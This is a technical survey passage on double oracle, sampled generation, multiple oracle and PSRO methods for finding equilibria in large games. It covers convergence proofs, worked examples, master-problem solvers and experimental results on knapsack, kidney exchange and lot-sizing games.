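The sampled game contains only the strategies found so far. Starting with at least one strategy for each player, the method repeats three steps:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the sampled game. This is the master problem.
2. For each player, find the best strategy in the full game against the others' equilibrium strategies. This is the best-response problem.
3. Stop if no player gains more than ε by switching. Otherwise, add the better strategies to the sampled game and start again.

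Here ε is in the game's payoff units. When the loop stops, the players have an ε-Nash equilibrium of the full game, because the best-response problem covers every strategy. The best-response problem can often be solved without listing the strategies. For example, if the competitors' strategies are fixed, the delivery company can find its best plan by solving an ordinary integer program.

Removing strategies from a zero-sum polymatrix game leaves a smaller zero-sum polymatrix game, so linear programming can solve every master problem. More generally, the sampled game is polymatrix whenever the full game has bilateral payoffs, meaning that each player's payoff is the sum of a term that depends on the player's own strategy and one term for each other player. Its payoff tables are smaller than those of the normal form. If five players have 20 strategies each, adding a strategy for one of them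 requires payoffs for 80 pairs of strategies, rather than for 160,000 combinations.

### A run with three colleagues

In the earlier example of three colleagues who pay each other, Ana earns a(b + c), Ben earns b(c − a) and Cleo earns −c(a + b), where a, b and c are their choices, 1 for North and −1 for South. Suppose everyone starts with North as their only action, and the method adds an action only for a player who gains by it.

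| Round | Ana's actions | Ben's actions | Cleo's actions | Equilibria (a, b, c) | Gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | North | North | (1, 1, 1) | Cleo gains 4 |
| 2 | North | North | Both | (1, 1, −1) | Ben gains 4 |
| 3 | North | Both | Both | (1, −1, c) for any c | Ana gains 2(1 − c) |
| 4 | Both | Both | Both | (a, −a, a) for any a | None |

In round 3, Ben goes to South to avoid Ana. Cleo then meets exactly one of the two wherever she goes, so she is indifferent and every value of c gives an equilibrium. If the solver returns c = 1, Ana has nothing to gain and the method stops, having solved the full game without adding South to Ana's actions. If the solver returns c = −1, Ana is alone at North and would gain 4 by moving, so the method needs another round. It also needs another round if c = 0, where she would gain 2. All these values solve the master problem,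 so the method can tell them apart only by solving the best-response problem.

### Why the loop stops

In a finite game, the loop finds an exact equilibrium even with ε = 0. Suppose a player gains by switching to some strategy. That strategy can't already be in the sampled game, because the player's current strategy is a best response among those. Every round except the last therefore adds at least one new strategy. If player i has $m_i$ strategies and starts with one of them, the number of rounds is at most

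$$1 + \sum_i (m_i - 1).$$

For the three colleagues this is 4, which the run reaches if the solver makes an unlucky choice in round 3.

With infinitely many strategies, we need a limit on how quickly payoffs can change. Suppose payoffs satisfy the Lipschitz condition, meaning that moving a player's strategy by a distance d changes that player's payoff by at most Ld, whatever the others do. None of the player's strategies in the sampled game earns more than the current payoff, so a new strategy that gains more than ε earns over ε more than each of them. It must therefore be more than ε/L away from all of them. A bounded set has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop must stop.

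For example, if L = 4, ε = 0.01 and a player chooses a number between −1 and 1, the strategies are more than 0.0025 apart, so there can be at most 800 of them. If a strategy consists of d numbers, the limit grows exponentially with d.

With ε = 0, the loop may never finish. In an example from Carvalho and colleagues, two players choose nonnegative numbers x and y. The first earns −x² + xy and the second earns −y² + xy, so each player's best response is half the other's number. If both start at 10, the method adds 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, but never reaches the only equilibrium, where both choose 0. The remaining gain shrinks by a factor of four per round and falls below one millionth after 14 rounds.

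Kroupa and Votroubek (2021), in *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games*, prove that the loop also stops for every ε above zero if payoffs are merely continuous and the strategy sets are closed and bounded. With ε = 0, the equilibria of the sampled games need not converge, but every convergent subsequence of them converges to an equilibrium of the full game.

Convergence can be slow without the Lipschitz condition. Votroubek tested a game where two players divide a budget among three fronts, and a player who commits z more than the opponent to a front wins √z there. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so winning a front by just 0.000036 instead of tying it earns 0.006. After 140 rounds and about eight minutes, a player could still gain 0.006 by changing strategy.

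### From hidden sensors to trained policies

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the double oracle algorithm for finite two-player zero-sum games. An oracle is a procedure that computes a best response. In the paper's example, a robot must cross a building while an opponent decides where to hide sensors. The robot's oracle uses a shortest-path algorithm to find the best route against a given mixture of sensor placements, and the opponent's oracle tries every placement. The term "master" comes from Benders' decomposition (1962), which splits a large linear program into a master program and a smaller problem. Column generation, which Bregman and Fokin used for zero-sum networks, uses a similar idea.

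With two players, the best responses also give bounds on the value of the game. The robot's lowest cost against the opponent's current strategy is a lower bound, and the highest cost that the opponent can impose on the robot's current strategy is an upper bound. The algorithm stops when these bounds are close enough.

On a map with 54 × 45 cells and 32 sensor placements, the double oracle algorithm took 1.9 seconds, while solving the full linear program took 57 seconds. On a map with 135 × 113 cells and 92 placements, the double oracle algorithm took 18 seconds, while the full program took almost two and a half hours, partly because it nearly exhausted the computer's memory. The double oracle algorithm needed between 14 and 47 rounds on the seven test problems.

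The sampled generation method of Carvalho and colleagues extends the loop to integer programming games with any number of players, whose interests need not be opposed. In each round, it checks the players in turn until it finds one who can gain more than ε by deviating, then adds one strategy for that player. That strategy doesn't have to be a best response. The strategy sets must be bounded, since otherwise the game may have no equilibrium.

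A modified version searches only for equilibria that use the newest strategy. If the previous sampled game had a single equilibrium, this search misses no equilibria. An equilibrium that didn't use the new strategy would also be an equilibrium of the previous game, but the new strategy has just ruled out the only one that game had. In the café run, this reasoning applies when Cleo and Ben get their second action, but not when Ana does, because the game in round 3 has many equilibria and one of them, (1, −1, 1), is still an equilibrium after she gets South. If the modified method finds no equilibrium with the newest strategy, it returns to an earlier sampled game and looks for a different equilibrium.

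Kroupa and Votroubek's multiple oracle algorithm is designed for continuous games with any number of players. In every round it adds a best response for each player.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) applied the loop to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. In its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each strategy is a policy, usually a neural network, that chooses actions based on what the player observes. A learning algorithm can train a new policy against the other players' policies, which stay fixed during training. The payoff tables come from simulated matches between policies.

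PSRO also lets the user choose which mixture of existing policies the new one responds to, and this mixture doesn't have to be an equilibrium of the sampled game. Always responding to the latest policy gives iterated best response, and responding to the plain average of all earlier policies gives fictitious play.

| Method | Games | Added in each round | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double oracle | Finite, two-player zero-sum | A best response for each player | Exact equilibrium |
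| Sampled generation | Integer programming, any number of players | One improving strategy for one player | Exact equilibrium if all variables are whole numbers, ε-equilibrium under the Lipschitz condition |
| Multiple oracle | Continuous, any number of players | A best response for each player | ε-equilibrium |
| PSRO | Any game that a computer can simulate | A trained policy for each player | None if the training is inexact |

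All four methods approximate the game from the inside, because they use only strategies that the players have. Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues (2023), in *Integer Programming Games*, contrast this with methods that work from the outside, such as Cut-and-Play, which start with strategy sets that are too large but have a simpler shape and gradually cut away the excess. These methods must check both whether the players can use the strategies in a proposed equilibrium and whether anyone gains by deviating, but Cut-and-Play can handle unbounded strategy sets.

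### How many rounds does it take?

The proof for finite games limits the number of rounds only to the number of strategies, which is too weak a bound to be useful if a player has a quadrillion of them. In tests the loop usually stops much sooner. Kroupa and Votroubek ran it on 100 random zero-sum polymatrix games with 20 actions per player, and it reached ε = 0.01 in about 18 rounds on average. It took about five rounds on zero-sum networks of five players with polynomial payoffs and strategies between −1 and 1.

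*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves that the loop is exponentially slow in some games. In one example, two players each name a number. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name the highest number allowed. But a player who expects the opponent to name 57 does best with 58, so the highest number in the sampled game rises by at most one per round. If the players write their numbers as 30 binary digits, the game has a short description but about a billion strategies. From a random start, the double oracle algorithm needs hundreds of millions of rounds on average.

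Small supports therefore don't guarantee that the loop finishes quickly, since each player uses a single strategy in this equilibrium. The loop can also reach a good approximation quickly when the supports are large. Suppose one player picks a string of 30 bits and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium requires all the strings, so the loop needs at least about a billion rounds to find one. But the error is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, so a 0.01-equilibrium takes only about 200.

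In other examples from Zhang and Sandholm, the slow run depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. If the higher number always wins just 1 point, every higher number is an equally good response, and the loop is slow only if it keeps choosing the smallest. In another of their games, the loop is slow only if it adds best responses that don't increase the player's payoff, so adding only responses that do, as in the café run, would prevent the slow run. Two variants, sequence-form and extensive-form double oracle, always finish in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game tree.

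Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, proved a broader limit on rules that use only the sampled game's payoffs to choose the mixture to which the next strategy responds. For any such rule and every N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies per player where the rule either never leads to an equilibrium or does so only after adding all N strategies. The rule doesn't use the missing strategies' payoffs, so those payoffs can make each best response a poor addition. The game can also be chosen so that a different sequence of mixtures reaches an equilibrium within S + 2 rounds, where S is the number of strategies the equilibrium uses, but finding those mixtures requires knowing the full game.

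As a practical compromise, Zhang and colleagues train responses to several mixtures in each round. For each response, they estimate the lowest regret the players could have in the full game by mixing only that response and the existing strategies. They keep the response with the lowest estimate, along with a further best response found during the evaluation. In Goofspiel, a bidding game played here with 13 cards, this measure of regret fell to 0.046. With the same amount of simulated play, ordinary PSRO, which responds to the sampled game's equilibrium, reached 0.193, and the best of the other methods reached 0.132. In Kuhn poker, a much smaller game, ordinary PSRO was slightly better. The new method covers only two-player zero-sum games.

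### What each round costs

The total running time also depends on how long it takes to solve the master problem and compute the best responses. In the robot experiments, finding routes took at least 90% of the time and the master problem almost none. With more players and no special structure, the master problem can become the bottleneck, since finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when the sampled game lists every payoff. *Integer Programming Games* states that methods for these games may need a doubly exponential number of steps.

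Bilateral payoffs can make both problems easier. In the games that Carvalho and colleagues tested, the payoff term for each pair of players is a sum of products of their quantities. An opponent's mixed strategy then affects a player's payoff only through the average of each quantity, so the best-response problem stays the same size however many strategies the opponent mixes.

In the sampled generation method, we can also save time in early rounds by solving the best-response problem with a quick heuristic, as long as it finds an improving strategy. But before stopping, we need proof that no player can gain more than ε. Votroubek warns that the method loses its convergence guarantee with local solvers, which may settle on a strategy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. If such a solver misses a profitable deviation, the loop can stop too early.

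The algorithm in *Incremental Multiple Oracle* (Martin and Sandholm, 2026) keeps a fixed number of strategies for each player, so its memory use doesn't grow. Instead of solving the master problem exactly, it slightly adjusts the probabilities at each step to reduce the players' regret in the sampled game. Instead of computing exact best responses, it slightly changes the strategies that currently respond best so that they earn more in the full game. Strategies in the sampled game can therefore improve over time, whereas in the other methods a strategy never changes after it is added.

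The evidence for this algorithm is experimental. Martin and Sandholm tested it on seven continuous games, including auctions and Gross's game, whose only equilibrium uses infinitely many strategies. The players' regret in the full game became small when the algorithm kept enough strategies for each player.

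## Which solver suits which master problem?

The best solver for a master problem depends on the structure of the sampled game. Much of this structure comes from the full game, because leaving out strategies only deletes rows and columns from the payoff tables.

### What a sampled game inherits

A sampled game inherits the full game's bilateral payoffs, so it is also polymatrix. If the full game has zero-sum or coordination payoffs, so does the sampled game, and any player weights that make the full game's payoffs zero-sum also work for the sampled game. If the network is a tree, leaving out strategies may remove an edge, but it can't create a cycle.

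Results for two-action games, such as the algorithm that guarantees a regret of 0.191 and the fast exact method for paths, no longer apply once the loop has given a player three strategies.

Sampled games may also lack a pure equilibrium that the full game has. Suppose two players can choose heads, tails or a third action that is always best. The full game has a pure equilibrium in which both choose the third action. But a sampled game with only heads and tails may be matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium.

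### Zero-sum interactions

If the interactions are zero-sum, possibly after weighting the players, linear programming solves every master problem exactly. Private costs make no difference. When player i gets a new strategy s, the program gains one variable, the probability $x_i(s)$, and one constraint,

$$w_i \ge u_i(s, x_{-i}).$$

The new variable also appears in the neighbours' constraints, and any private cost of s appears in the objective.

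In the café run from the previous section, Ana, Ben and Cleo all start with North as their only action, and Cleo then gets South. If p is the probability that she goes there, the constraints are

$$w_{\text{Ana}} \ge 2 - 2p, \qquad w_{\text{Ben}} \ge -2p, \qquad w_{\text{Cleo}} \ge -2, \qquad w_{\text{Cleo}} \ge 2,$$

where the last one is new. The smallest possible total is 4 − 4p. It equals 4 at the old solution, p = 0, which is exactly what Cleo gains by deviating. The new optimum is p = 1, where the total is 0.

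In every round, raising $w_i$ by the amount that player $i$ gains from the new strategy makes the old solution feasible again. The objective then equals that gain (times the player's weight, if there is one). The solver therefore starts from a feasible point whose distance from the optimum is known.

### Other payoffs

In a coordination network, improving moves lead to a pure equilibrium. This still works with private costs, if we add them to the potential.

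For other bilateral payoffs, the exact options are support search, Lemke's algorithm and mixed-integer programming. A new strategy roughly doubles the number of possible supports in support search. It adds only one pair to the complementarity problem in Lemke's algorithm, or one probability and one 0–1 variable to the integer program.

If payoffs are not bilateral and there are three or more players, the equations for a fixed support are no longer linear. Kroupa and Votroubek solved such master problems with Gambit, a library of game solvers. They used the global Newton method and switched to iterated polymatrix approximation when it failed. They report that Gambit's solvers sometimes return nothing or run forever. Another option is to settle for a correlated equilibrium.

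| Interactions in the full game | Solver for the master problem | Result | Worst case for one master problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, possibly after weighting | Linear program | Exact Nash equilibrium | Polynomial time |
| Coordination | Improving moves | Pure Nash equilibrium | Exponentially many moves, but polynomial in 1/ε for an ε-equilibrium |
| Bilateral, on a tree | Tables with rounding | ε-Nash equilibrium | Polynomial in 1/ε while the number of strategies per player stays below a constant |
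| Other bilateral payoffs | Support search, Lemke's algorithm or integer program | Exact Nash equilibrium | Exponential time |
| Other bilateral payoffs | Descent on the largest regret | Regret of about half the payoff range | Polynomial time |
| Not bilateral | General solvers | Usually an approximate Nash equilibrium | Exponential time, and some methods may not converge |
| Any | Linear program over outcomes | Exact correlated equilibrium | Polynomial in the number of outcomes of the sampled game |

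### One support is not the whole problem

Carvalho and colleagues write that with bilateral payoffs the problem "becomes solvable in polynomial time", but this refers only to checking one fixed combination of supports, not to solving the whole master problem. If two players have 14 strategies each, there are about 268 million combinations, and the solver may have to check many of them. Similarly, Kroupa and Votroubek state in places that polymatrix games are solvable in polynomial time, but the theorem they cite requires the game to be zero-sum.

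The knapsack game of Carvalho and colleagues shows why bilateral payoffs are not enough. Several companies each choose which projects to invest in, subject to a budget. Let $x^p_j$ be 1 if company p invests in project j and 0 otherwise. Its payoff is

$$u_p = \sum_j v^p_j x^p_j + \sum_{k \ne p} \sum_j c^{pk}_j x^p_j x^k_j,$$

where $v^p_j$ is the project's value to p, and $c^{pk}_j$ is what p gains or loses if k invests in it too.

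Any polymatrix game can appear as a sampled game of a knapsack game. For every two interacting players, we create one project for each pair of strategies, r for one player and s for the other. Each strategy consists of all the projects whose pair includes it, and we make the budgets large enough to allow this. Then r and s have exactly one project in common, and we can set its two coefficients c to the players' payoffs when they play r and s. The master problem of a knapsack game is therefore PPAD-hard in general, even with two companies.

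### When the knapsack game becomes a linear program

The knapsack game is zero-sum apart from private terms if there are positive weights λ such that

$$\lambda_p c^{pk}_j + \lambda_k c^{kp}_j = 0 \quad \text{for every two companies } p, k \text{ and every project } j.$$

The weighted interactions between p and k then cancel on every project. The condition is also necessary if each company may invest in nothing or in any single project, because we can then test each project separately. The values v don't matter, since they are private.

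For example, suppose company 1 gains 4 and company 2 loses 2 when both invest in the first project, while company 1 loses 6 and company 2 gains 3 when both invest in the second. Multiplying company 1's payoffs by 1 and company 2's by 2 makes them sum to zero in both cases. If both companies lost money by sharing a project, no positive weights would do this.

Let $y^p_j$ be the total probability of p's sampled strategies that include project j. When the condition holds, the master problem is

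$$\min \sum_p \lambda_p \Big( w_p - \sum_j v^p_j y^p_j \Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_p \ge \sum_j s_j \Big( v^p_j + \sum_{k \ne p} c^{pk}_j y^k_j \Big)$$

for every company p and each of its sampled strategies s, where $s_j$ is 1 if s includes project j.

A sampled game may pass the test even if the full game fails it. If all of one company's sampled strategies include project j, or none of them do, its interaction with the other companies on that project doesn't affect the test. So we can repeat the test each round and use the linear program as long as the sampled game passes.

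The test games of Carvalho and colleagues almost never satisfy the condition. They drew the coefficients independently from the integers from −100 to 100, so with equal weights, even a single project shared by two companies has only a 1 in 201 chance of satisfying it.

### Knapsacks, kidneys and production plans

Carvalho and colleagues solved their master problems with the support search of Porter, Nudelman and Shoham. They chose it because it is fast in practice, simple to program and easy to combine with rules about which supports to try first. They tested it on three games with bilateral payoffs.

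The experiments used ten knapsack games of each size, with budgets from tight to loose and a time limit of one hour each. In the kidney exchange game, two countries each have patients with willing but incompatible donors. Each country chooses exchanges among its own patient–donor pairs and proposes exchanges with the other country. An exchange between the countries takes place only if both propose it. In the lot-sizing game, firms plan production and sales over many periods, and the price falls as total sales rise.

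The table gives averages over the solved games for the modified version of the method, which looks for equilibria that use the newest strategy.

| Game | Players | Size | Solved | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 2 | 40 projects | 10 of 10 | 13.7 | 1.6 |
| Knapsack | 2 | 80 projects | 9 of 10 | 18.2 | 5.7 |
| Knapsack | 2 | 100 projects | 8 of 10 | 19.4 | 183 |
| Knapsack | 3 | 20 projects | 10 of 10 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
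| Knapsack | 3 | 40 projects | 8 of 10 | 18.0 | 2.2 |
| Kidney exchange | 2 | 80 pairs | 50 of 50 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Lot-sizing | 2 | 100 periods | 10 of 10 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| Lot-sizing | 3 | 100 periods | 10 of 10 | 34.2 | 1.6 |

In the knapsack games, the master problem was the bottleneck. In both unsolved games with 100 projects, one player had 15 strategies and the other had 14 when time ran out. A problem of that size is tiny for a linear program, but it allows about 537 million combinations of supports.

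Requiring the newest strategy to be in the support roughly halved the running time for most sizes. The exception was 100 projects, where one game took 1,297 seconds with the requirement and 143 seconds without it, because the two versions found different intermediate equilibria and so generated different strategies.

The loop was still much faster than listing all strategies. With ten projects and two players, it took 0.02 seconds on average. Support search on the full game, where each player has up to 1,024 strategies, did not finish within an hour in two of the ten cases and took about two minutes on average in the others.

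In the lot-sizing game a different method was faster still. In a period where the price is $a - b(q_1 + q_2)$, firm 1's revenue is

$$(a - bq_1)q_1 - bq_1q_2.$$

The last term is the same for both firms, so this is a coordination game with private terms. Carvalho and colleagues could therefore find a pure equilibrium by maximising the potential directly. This took at most 0.07 seconds on average, even with three firms and 100 periods.

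### A mixed-integer master problem

*Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria for Integer Programming Games* (Duguet, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) uses an integer program for the master problem. The program minimises the number of strategies the players use, since equilibria often have small supports.

In the test game, two to seven online retailers decide how much to sell in each of two to ten markets and how much to spend on protection against cyberattacks. Customers pay more when average security is higher, and each retailer's security lowers the others' risk of attack. These effects are all sums over pairs of retailers, so the sampled games are polymatrix. Linear programming doesn't apply because retailers who sell in the same market lower each other's revenue.

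Duguet and colleagues generated 1,620 games using three formulas for the cost of security, and allowed 900 seconds per game. They solved all the games with up to four retailers, in about 16 rounds on average. With five to seven retailers, they solved between 93% and 96%, depending on the formula and method, in about 40 rounds.

Replacing the security cost with a piecewise linear function makes the best-response problem easier. In tests with five to seven retailers and the most difficult cost formula, this reduced the geometric mean time from 48 seconds to 6, but for a formula that the original solver handled well, it increased the time from 1.6 seconds to 2.6. The number of rounds hardly changed in either case.

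### Correlated equilibria of sampled games

For a correlated equilibrium, the master problem is a linear program over the outcomes of the sampled game, and its objective can be to maximise the players' total payoff. The best-response problem also changes, since we have to check, for every strategy the mediator might recommend, whether a player who hears that recommendation would prefer a different strategy.

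Carvalho and colleagues found correlated equilibria in all ten two-player knapsack games with 100 projects, in 3.2 seconds on average. They then looked for a Nash equilibrium that used only strategies recommended by the correlated equilibrium and gave both players the same payoffs. They found one in every two-player test, including the two games that support search had failed to solve in an hour. For two players, it may therefore be worth computing a correlated equilibrium first, even if the goal is a Nash equilibrium.

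The results were worse for three players. With 40 projects, only three of the nine correlated equilibria they found led to a Nash equilibrium in this way. Computing a correlated equilibrium at this size took 208 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for the eight games that support search solved, although Carvalho and colleagues describe correlated equilibria as generally much faster to compute. The loop needed 47 rounds instead of 18, and the number of outcomes grows quickly with three players. In one game the players ended up with 52, 32 and 20 strategies, which gives 33,280 outcomes.

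In the kidney exchange games, every correlated equilibrium put all its probability on a single outcome, so it was also a Nash equilibrium. But with 80 pairs, computing a correlated equilibrium took 5.2 seconds, compared with 1.0 for a Nash equilibrium, because the program checked every sampled strategy as a possible recommendation. Carvalho and colleagues note that skipping the strategies the mediator never recommends would have made it faster than computing a Nash equilibrium.

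### Reusing the previous solution

Consecutive sampled games differ by only one or a few strategies, so their equilibria are often similar. Carvalho and colleagues therefore prioritize supports close in size to those of the previous equilibrium, and strategies that had a high probability there, when searching for supports. Integer solvers can also start from the previous equilibrium.

Lemke–Howson is harder to restart because it has to begin at an equilibrium of the current game or at an artificial starting point. The previous equilibrium is no longer an equilibrium once a player gains a better strategy, and the new strategy may also change the polytopes whose edges the algorithm follows.

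In coordination networks, reusing the previous solution also limits the number of rounds. Suppose the master problem returned a pure equilibrium, and a player can gain more than ε with a new strategy. We switch that player to the new strategy and let everyone continue with improving moves. The switch raises the potential by more than ε, and the later moves never lower it. If the potential can vary by at most R in the full game, at most R/ε rounds can add a strategy, however many strategies the players have.

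### Which equilibrium comes out

The loop stops at the first equilibrium that passes the best-response check, so its result can depend on where it starts. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with two firms that can each pay a setup cost to enter a market with price 15 − (q₁ + q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the quantities the firms sell. We use a setup cost of 30, which gives two pure equilibria. In each, one firm sells 7.5 and the other stays out. Carvalho and colleagues use a setup cost of 15, but they overlook a third pure equilibrium at that cost, in which both firms sell 5.

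If the loop starts with quantities of 2 and 5, the first firm leaves because it can't recover its setup cost, and the second then raises its quantity to 7.5. If the loop starts with 4 and 1, the first firm raises its quantity to 7, the second leaves, and the first raises its quantity again, to 7.5.

The starting point also mattered in the kidney exchange games. Carvalho and colleagues started each country with the plan it would choose if it controlled both countries, because starting from purely national plans led to fewer transplants. The equilibria they found achieved about 90% of the maximum possible number of transplants. The order in which the loop checks the players also affects the result and the speed. Carvalho and colleagues begin with the player who has gone longest without a new strategy, because with a fixed order the loop tends to settle the game between the first two players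 before it considers the third.

If the interactions are zero-sum, we can use a second linear program to choose among the equilibria of a sampled game. It keeps the first program's objective at its minimum and maximises either the sum of the $w_i$ or one of them. At an equilibrium $w_i$ is player i's payoff, so this finds an equilibrium with the highest total payoff or the highest payoff for one player. For other bilateral payoffs, choosing an equilibrium this way is NP-hard in general.

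The best equilibrium of a sampled game may not be the best in the full game, because a better one may use strategies that the loop never generated. In their 2023 tutorial, Carvalho and colleagues describe an extension by Crönert and Minner that uses an integer program for the master problem and can list all equilibria if every variable is a whole number.

### Errors in the master problem

Solving the master problem approximately doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because the loop's stopping test doesn't depend on how the current strategies were found.

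But a rough solution can prevent the loop from making progress. Suppose the master solver allows a regret of η within the sampled game. If η is larger than ε, a player's best response may gain more than ε and already be in the sampled game, so the loop can neither stop nor add a new strategy. If η is at most ε, every strategy that gains more than ε must be new.

For infinite strategy sets, a larger η also raises the limit on the number of rounds. If payoffs satisfy the Lipschitz condition with constant L, each new strategy is more than (ε − η)/L away from the player's earlier ones. In the previous section's example with L = 4 and ε = 0.01, setting η to 0.005 raises the limit from 800 strategies to 1,600.

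For two players, Carvalho and colleagues suggest a very fast method that guarantees a regret of at most half the payoff range. It would eliminate most of the computation in the master problem, but the loop would then be guaranteed to finish only if ε is at least half the payoff range.

If the best-response solver can miss gains of up to β, the final strategies form only an (ε + β)-equilibrium, so Duguet and colleagues subtract the solver's tolerance from ε before testing whether to stop. They also prove that if each player's private term is off by at most δ, an ε-equilibrium of the approximate game is an (ε + 2δ)-equilibrium of the original. For a total error of 0.0001, they set δ to 0.000025 and ε to 0.00005.

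A fast variant first solves a much rougher approximation, with δ = 0.05, and uses the result to start the accurate run, which then takes fewer than five rounds.

Some error may be unavoidable. *When do Mixed-Integer Games Admit Rational Equilibria?* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-player game with rational data whose only pure equilibrium contains the irrational number 2 − 2√2. A loop that calculates with fractions can approach this equilibrium but can't return it exactly.

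### When a faster master solver does not help

In some games the master problem is easy and the best-response problem is hard. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński (2024), in *Efficient Method for Finding Optimal Strategies in Chopstick Auctions*, study games in which two players divide resources among battlefields, and each tries to win more battlefields than the other or to win a majority. The game is zero-sum, so linear programming solves the master problem, but they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find best responses unless P = NP.

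With 25 units and 20 equally valuable battlefields, a player has more than a trillion strategies. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński reduce these to 1,946 by assigning the amounts to battlefields in random order, so that only the list of amounts matters. Each payoff is then an average over all possible orders, which they compute with a fast algorithm. The double oracle loop saves time mainly because it doesn't need the whole payoff table.

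If a player's payoff is instead a sum over battlefields, we may not need the loop. Gupta and Mehta's *Nash equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games* (2018) solves such games in polynomial time for any number of players, as long as all payoffs add up to zero. With 20 soldiers and ten battlefields, a player has about ten million strategies, but payoffs depend only on 210 probabilities, one for each number of soldiers the player could send to each battlefield.

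Gupta and Mehta write the linear program for zero-sum polymatrix games in terms of these probabilities. It has exponentially many constraints, but the ellipsoid method needs only a fast way to find a violated one. They look for one by optimising one player's allocation, battlefield by battlefield. The same approach would work for zero-sum knapsack games if project costs and budgets are small positive whole numbers, because we can quickly optimise a single player's choice there too.

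The loop is also unnecessary if the full game is small. Kroupa and Votroubek needed 0.29 seconds on average for random zero-sum polymatrix games with 20 actions per player, but a single linear program can solve games of this size.

The number of rounds can also be the main problem, as in the game from the previous section where the higher number wins. A faster master solver can't reduce the number of rounds unless it also leads to better new strategies.

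Another option is to avoid the master problem. In *Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Nash Equilibrium Problems*, Duguet, Harks and colleagues (2025) note that the sampled generation method depends critically on solving sampled games efficiently. Their algorithm searches the players' joint choices directly and excludes regions that can't contain an equilibrium. When it finishes, it has found a pure equilibrium or proved that none exists. It suits applications where randomised strategies are not acceptable.
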